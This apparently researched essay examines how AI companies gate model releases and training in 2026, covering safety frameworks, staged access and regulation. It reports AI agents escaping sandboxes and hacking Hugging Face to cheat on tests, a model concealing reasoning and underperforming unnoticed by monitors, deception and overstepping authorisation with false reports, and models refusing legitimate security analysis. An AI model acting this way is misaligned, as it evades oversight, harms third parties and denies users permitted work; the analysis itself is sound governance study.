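With Commey's baseline values of 2.5 for d and 0.95 for a, the chance is about 33% for the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable, 58% for 168 days, and 70% for a year. Waiting longer than a year adds little, because the chance cannot exceed 72%. If attackers need only six months on average, the chance for 168 days falls to 49%. With slow defenders (d = 0.5) and fast attackers (a = 4), it is only 11% even for a year. Faster patching can therefore help more than a longer delay.

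Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing open weights with built-in safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the combinations Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and 32.3% with a wider one.

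It is still unknown how quickly attackers find substitutes. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the leading open-weight models of July 2026 performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Both estimates suggest that a head start of more than a year would be mostly wasted, although a determined attacker could find a substitute sooner and many attackers would take longer to use one.

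### Does early access favour large firms?

Glasswing's launch partners, which included some of the richest companies in the world, got a powerful tool months before smaller competitors. Commey notes that controlled access also protects the AI company's subscription revenue and keeps its customers dependent, whether or not it improves security. An AI company may therefore restrict a model for longer than the public interest requires.

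Starting with large firms still makes sense because billions of people use their software and benefit from the repairs without access to the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners in its June expansion could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital gains when Microsoft fixes Windows, but not if its weak point is a specialist program from a vendor outside the scheme.

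So the objection is partly right, and the remedy is to choose recipients by how many people depend on their software and to help those who cannot use the access on their own. Anthropic has moved in that direction by offering regular scans at no cost (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). But volunteers mostly lack the time to check and fix flaws, and more scanning adds to that work. The original budget had the same imbalance, with 25 times as much set aside for model use as for donations to open-source security groups. Commey suggests basing the end of a head start on results, such as tested patches and the share of important software covered, rather than on a date.

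### Open weights cannot be rolled back

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so any staged release has to happen before the weights are published. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 model through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. A gap of that length gives the company time to find common faults while it can still switch the model off, but not to find harms that develop slowly. The company must also be willing to postpone publication if it finds a fault.

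Developers also cannot learn from hosted use what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning them as an attacker might.

Model weights can't be recalled once published, which is a strong argument for caution, but withholding them can also hurt defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that security teams have a vetted open-weight model ready for such emergencies.

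## Go or no-go decisions in company safety frameworks

Before a company decides who gets a model first in a staged release, it has to decide whether to release the model at all. Most leading developers have published a safety framework that explains how they make this decision.

To stop a launch, a framework needs five things: a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, safeguards the company must have in place above it, an internal body that reviews the evidence, and a named person who decides. Without a test, nobody knows when a model has crossed the threshold, and if nobody is named to decide, a bad result may lead only to discussion.

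### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI begins by choosing which abilities to track. It tracks an ability if it can measure it and if the ability could plausibly cause severe harm that was not possible with the tools of 2021 and that would be immediate or impossible to prevent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas qualify, each with two thresholds:

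| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
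| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that might reach a new threshold. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed that threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools. They treat the result as a minimum because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or red teaming by experts.

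OpenAI can still release a model that reaches High, but it must first have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting on its own. Safeguards against malicious users include refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted customers. Safeguards against the model acting on its own include limits on what it can access and evidence that it follows instructions and does not deceive people. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

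The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can make it without the group's advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

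The tests are scored, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable in the final decision to launch. Two careful people could therefore read the same reports and disagree about whether to go ahead.

The framework also doesn't cover most of the visible harm that AI products have caused so far. Neither ChatGPT's flattery nor Grok's altered photographs involved any of the three abilities it tracks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies had capability thresholds as of August 2025. One was xAI, and four months later Grok was altering photographs on X to undress the people in them.

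### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, it added one for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Once a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before an external launch. In 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

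Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Its decisions therefore depend less on fixed thresholds than OpenAI's do, and more on an overall argument about risk that outsiders can read.

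### Astra: rated Critical, then released

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, on 1 September and launched GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it built an attack that could take over a computer when the user's browser opened a web page. It also combined several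 flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

These results are impressive, but the definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI described only a few. The company had to use judgement in applying the threshold, and it chose the stricter reading, which made the launch harder.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. If refusals were the only protection, an attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore added filters outside the model, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and monitoring across conversations.

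The company also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative. In July, OpenAI models under test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so staff recreated the hardest tasks from that test and added tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Staff also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

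OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When researchers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does this unprompted. But the framework depends on tests of ability, so a model that could hide its ability might be rated below a threshold it had crossed.

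According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI decided the safeguards were sufficient and began a staged release of Astra, in which only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking abilities.

The decision delayed OpenAI by several weeks and lost it some sales of the model's most distinctive skill. The company also pays for the computing power to monitor every use of Astra that involves tools, an expense it calls significant. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can also mistakenly stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI has not given a dollar figure for any of these effects.

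It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about development. It paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and held back larger runs until late August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. A strict reading of the rule would have required OpenAI to halt all development until it had set a standard for Critical models, though the company could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It described Astra's safeguards in detail, which sets a precedent for the next such model, but it does not seem to have published a revised framework with requirements for Critical models.

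On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had said were real. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Its finding and the institute's can both be correct, since they come from different scenarios, but OpenAI's tests before launch evidently covered too few scenarios.

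### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved

The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed the report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false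 report may never learn that the model overstepped.

The model's safety problems also seem to be linked to the abilities that would have made it sell. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model was expected to be much better at completing tasks without human help. Jain said it had become more persistent. A persistent agent finishes more work, but it may also try harder to get around restrictions.

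OpenAI's public remarks did not include scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell short of the required standard by a little or a lot. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Jain spoke of a bar for safety and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. She didn't refer to a capability threshold either. The framework does consider alignment indirectly, since evidence that a model doesn't deceive people can help justify releasing a dangerous one. But the decision looks more like an application of OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. If so, the year's most striking no-go decision was based mainly on something other than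 the thresholds companies created for such decisions.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is simpler than deciding how much deception is acceptable, and it works well if the predecessor was safe enough. Here the predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, so a new model could pass the comparison and still behave as Astra did in the British simulations.

The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models that month. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it kept the results of the expensive pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) covered the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving the earlier model therefore left OpenAI without an improved flagship for perhaps a month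 or two, a real but not ruinous loss in this market.

### Anthropic's hold on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also announced a delay in training.

OpenAI shelved one model because of how it behaved, while Anthropic is holding all new frontier models because of the filters around them. Anthropic's hold follows the same logic as a safety framework, in which a company delays a model that is dangerous enough to need a safeguard until that safeguard is good enough. In June, however, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week after writing that no existing safeguards were strong enough.

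During the hold, Anthropic gives up sales of new models to the general public while its rivals can keep launching theirs. It can still offer restricted access, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and it will decide for itself when the filters are good enough. The hold was also only five days old in early December. A more telling test will come if a competitor releases something much better and Anthropic's customers start to leave.

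### The company judges itself

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but called it "negligent and naive" to let any private company make such decisions. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Google, Meta or Musk's company may not. Several of the academics quoted by the Science Media Centre also welcomed the decision and asked for independent oversight or regulation.

OpenAI's framework does little to address this objection. Altman or his designate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and makes the final decision. The board is the main check on him, and it can act only on what it learns. OpenAI promises to involve outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants them and suitable ones are available, which leaves the choice to the company.

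OpenAI went further in November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publication. This is a substantial improvement because assessors inside a company can find problems it would not have volunteered, but being able to publish criticism does not let them stop a launch.

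There is a reasonable case for leaving the first decision with the developer, because its staff know the model best and can stop work the same day, whereas a regulator would need time, expertise and access. That supports having an internal gate, but not relying on it alone. The British institute's findings on Astra show that outsiders can catch things a developer's own tests miss, though the results came out 25 days after the launch.

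David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because few people were better placed to compare the published reports with what happened inside the company. But it is one person's general judgement of the culture, and it does not show that any particular report was wrong or that OpenAI should have stopped a particular launch. OpenAI's reply also has some support, since the company had shelved a flagship model days earlier.

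### The company can change the rules

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 version of its safety framework dropped that rule. OpenAI explained that it had not used the "low" and "medium" levels in practice. It also saw flaws in its old method of adding safeguards to a model and then rerunning the capability tests.

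The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule concerned the risk that remained after safeguards, so a very capable model could in principle have passed under either version. But the rewrite replaced "medium," a defined level, with "sufficiently minimize," which is undefined. Some experts praised the rewrite's clearer categories and its new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were worried.

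Anthropic's 2026 revision is a clearer case of a company loosening a commitment as it became harder to keep. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. That could be true, but the commitment was supposed to hold under that same pressure.

Companies need to be able to change their safety frameworks, because in 2023 few people knew how to test for the dangers that matter now. OpenAI's plan to review its framework at least once a year is therefore sensible. But under OpenAI's rules, changes are approved the same way as launches: the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. A company under release pressure can therefore loosen a rule to release a model instead of overriding the rule. One remedy would be to apply any looser rule only to models whose training starts after the change, so that nobody could rewrite a threshold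 to fit a model that was waiting for release.

### The clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

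The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once the same dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI blocks 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival releases an equally capable one that blocks 80%. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filters will mostly inconvenience honest customers.

OpenAI could cut the share of attacks it blocks from 99% to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, but 15% of attempts on its model would then succeed instead of 1%. If the rival's model is weaker, more expensive or little known, many attackers who would have failed would now succeed. OpenAI would have to judge whether that increase is "meaningful" while it is losing customers to a less careful competitor.

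In the repeated game between two companies, a threat to cut testing if the other does can keep both careful. The clause could work this way, and its publicity requirement helps because each company needs to see what the other is doing. But the clause could also spread one company's carelessness to the whole industry. If every developer had such a clause, all could lower their standards towards those of the least careful firm, though none would have to fall below them.

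The framework also lets rivals' behaviour affect a launch in a less noticed way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, and no public announcement is required. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not cite the clause, so there is no sign that a rival's conduct lowered the safety standard in that case.

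### What a shelved model proves

OpenAI's internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model with a planned launch date. This was a change from a year and a half earlier, when the company overrode its testers' doubts about an update that made its model flatter users because the A/B test looked good.

It is harder to say how much credit OpenAI deserves, because it had strong reasons to be cautious that September whether or not it cared about safety. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the cancellation, and Altman had publicly joined calls for a slowdown. Another incident, this time from a model OpenAI knew to be deceptive, would have been disastrous for the company. Its own share of the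 loss, λ in the earlier inequality, was therefore unusually high.

Cancelling a model is weaker evidence that a company puts safety first when the company is under public pressure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to put safety first or to care only about profit. A safety-first company would shelve a model like this 90% of the time. A profit-only company would do so 10% of the time in a quiet month, so a cancellation should raise the observer's confidence that the company puts safety first from 50% to 90%. Under intense public pressure, a profit-only company might shelve it 60% of the time, and the same cancellation would then raise the observer's confidence only to 60%.

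Publicity is a weak explanation for the decision, because a newspaper broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it and investors had been responding badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity move meant to suggest that OpenAI's models are dangerously powerful.

There are also too few cases to estimate how reliably the gate works. Developers often discard candidate models, and outsiders heard about this one because it had a name and a launch date. They do not know how many others OpenAI stopped, or how many with similar faults it released. Published scores, with a pass mark set beforehand, would be better evidence of the gate's reliability than another cancellation.

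GPT-6.2 Astra would be a useful model to test first. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failure. Only tests in situations the developers had not used could show whether OpenAI fixed the deception or just improved the score. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers, but the model still existed, and unreleased models can cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to customers either.

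## Checks during training and internal use

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no launch review would have examined it. A check at public launch comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training, testing or internal use.

### The Hugging Face incident

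According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to leave each other messages and get online. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' behaviour caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not realise what the agents had been doing, so staff repaired the system and restarted the hacking tests.

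One test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

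OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they had read online that the test also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced this kind of cheating and that its agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. It had also run its internal tests without many of the safeguards it gives customers. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made a model up to 100 or more times less likely to attack infrastructure. The internal tests also ran without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than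 a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blames missing safeguards and poor escalation, not a deadline, so the case is weak evidence that release pressure causes harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests.

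Outside testers have usually examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a tester who sees only the finished model cannot check those procedures.

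### Pauses, isolation and monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also responding to Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking.

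OpenAI then strengthened the isolation around its research models, so that breaking through one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

The monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is far better than seven weeks but still long enough for it to do a lot.

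OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. A company that skipped monitoring could therefore run its models about 20% more than a rival with the same number of chips, so competition gives companies a reason to cut this check too.

After the August pause, OpenAI announced in late September that it had again paused training of its latest models, as reports grew of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how training had resumed behind stronger barriers. To test those barriers, the company had its strongest models attack them, and the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should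 have been separate. The result suggests that isolated training environments also need monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds after someone gives the order.

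### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, the day the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI proposed a check much earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

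*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as covering a system "in a given context". An aircraft maker can write one for a fixed design whose parts have known failure rates. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so an argument that was sound when a run began may no longer hold when it ends.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure for training runs. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, isolate it and monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI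 was still putting these measures in place and expected to revise them.

The vetoes are a real improvement on the company's launch procedure, in which Altman or someone he designates decides. How much they add depends on how independently the three people judge. Suppose, as an invented example, that each would veto a dangerous run half the time. At least one would stop it 87.5% of the time if they judged independently, but only 50% of the time if they always agreed. All three work for the same company and read the same documents, so a good dissent report may be worth more than a third veto.

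This procedure might have prevented only part of what happened in July. A reviewer reading the safety case could have noticed that no monitors covered the hacking tests. But the safety case would also have relied on the isolation, which OpenAI had tested and which failed because of flaws nobody knew about.

Westover (2026) makes a broader objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers under pressure to continue will rely on loose judgement and may approve dangerous work. The paper's other objection is that stopping only dangerous deployments ignores other risks, such as the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's version partly addresses this because it applies before and during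 training. It has no good answer to the first objection, because the dissent report and the vetoes make weak arguments easier to challenge but do not make a strong one possible.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first assignments for the four organisations assessing it from the inside. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Access or duration |
|---|---|---|
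| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Staff embedded at OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
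| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |

Apollo Research's publication rights are fairly strong in some respects. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from them but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

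*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one, so if Transluce found a similar danger, the public might never hear about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question management.

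Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding about poor management.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme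 because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks that it falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

The Slack restriction matters because someone at OpenAI had seen the warning signs of the July incident in May, and an assessor who could read staff discussions might have noticed that nobody acted on them. The short assignments are another weakness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, while OpenAI's pilot with Apollo lasts four months and its pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks.

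### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. The delay is separate from Anthropic's hold on general releases, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents it as a delayed release. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

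As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, or work to make models more capable. A model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults or gain access to sensitive systems, so the company has reason to test it first. Two weeks should be enough to run known tests, but OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing.

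The training delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because research continues at Anthropic and its rivals. To illustrate with invented numbers, if smaller experiments keep Anthropic's research moving at 80% of its usual pace, the company loses about eight days of progress in six weeks. If Anthropic accounts for a third of the industry's progress and its rivals carry on as before, the industry loses less than three days.

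The delay can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it well. Its staff would have worked on security during those weeks anyway, but the delay lets them finish more of that work before there is a more capable model that could test their security or be stolen. The delay could also influence other companies. Westover argues that a company shows it is serious by slowing down now despite the drawbacks, which makes coordination easier, while a promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe.

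Amodei similarly hopes that rivals will copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. Some evidence supports this, since Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. But OpenAI then granted much narrower access than he promised, and copying a training delay would be a much bigger sacrifice for the company than hosting a few assessors.

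## Binding rules and agreements among competitors

A company that delays a model alone loses part of its lead. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead that waits six weeks alone loses almost half its lead. If its competitors have to wait too, it keeps its lead and still gets the extra time for safety work.

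Anthropic seems willing to wait longer under a common rule than alone. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had dipped below the offer price the week before the announcement. Amodei says the 14-day wait may get longer, so investor pressure may not be the whole explanation.

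A common rule has to bind companies that would not follow it voluntarily, as Senator Adam Schiff argued about independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). As in the two-company game, the expected penalty must also exceed what a company gains by breaking the rule.

### Disclosure, testing and permission

A disclosure rule makes a company publish how it tested a model and what it found. The company still decides when to launch, but customers and courts can see how careful it was. Such a rule could have made Google publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on release day instead of three weeks later.

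A testing rule requires particular checks, and sometimes requires an outsider to run them. Such a rule could have made OpenAI run the expensive fine-tuning tests that it had reportedly run only on older models. A permission rule is the strictest, because it bars a company from releasing a model until a regulator agrees. This gives the final decision to someone who does not profit from the launch.

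Most existing law on frontier models requires disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, as many leading companies were already doing.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the strictest duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act cover very large models. All three laws measure size by the number of calculations used in training.

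| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million a year | Much the same | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ calculations |
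| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model and its risk assessment | Much the same | Test the model, reduce serious risks and document the work |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

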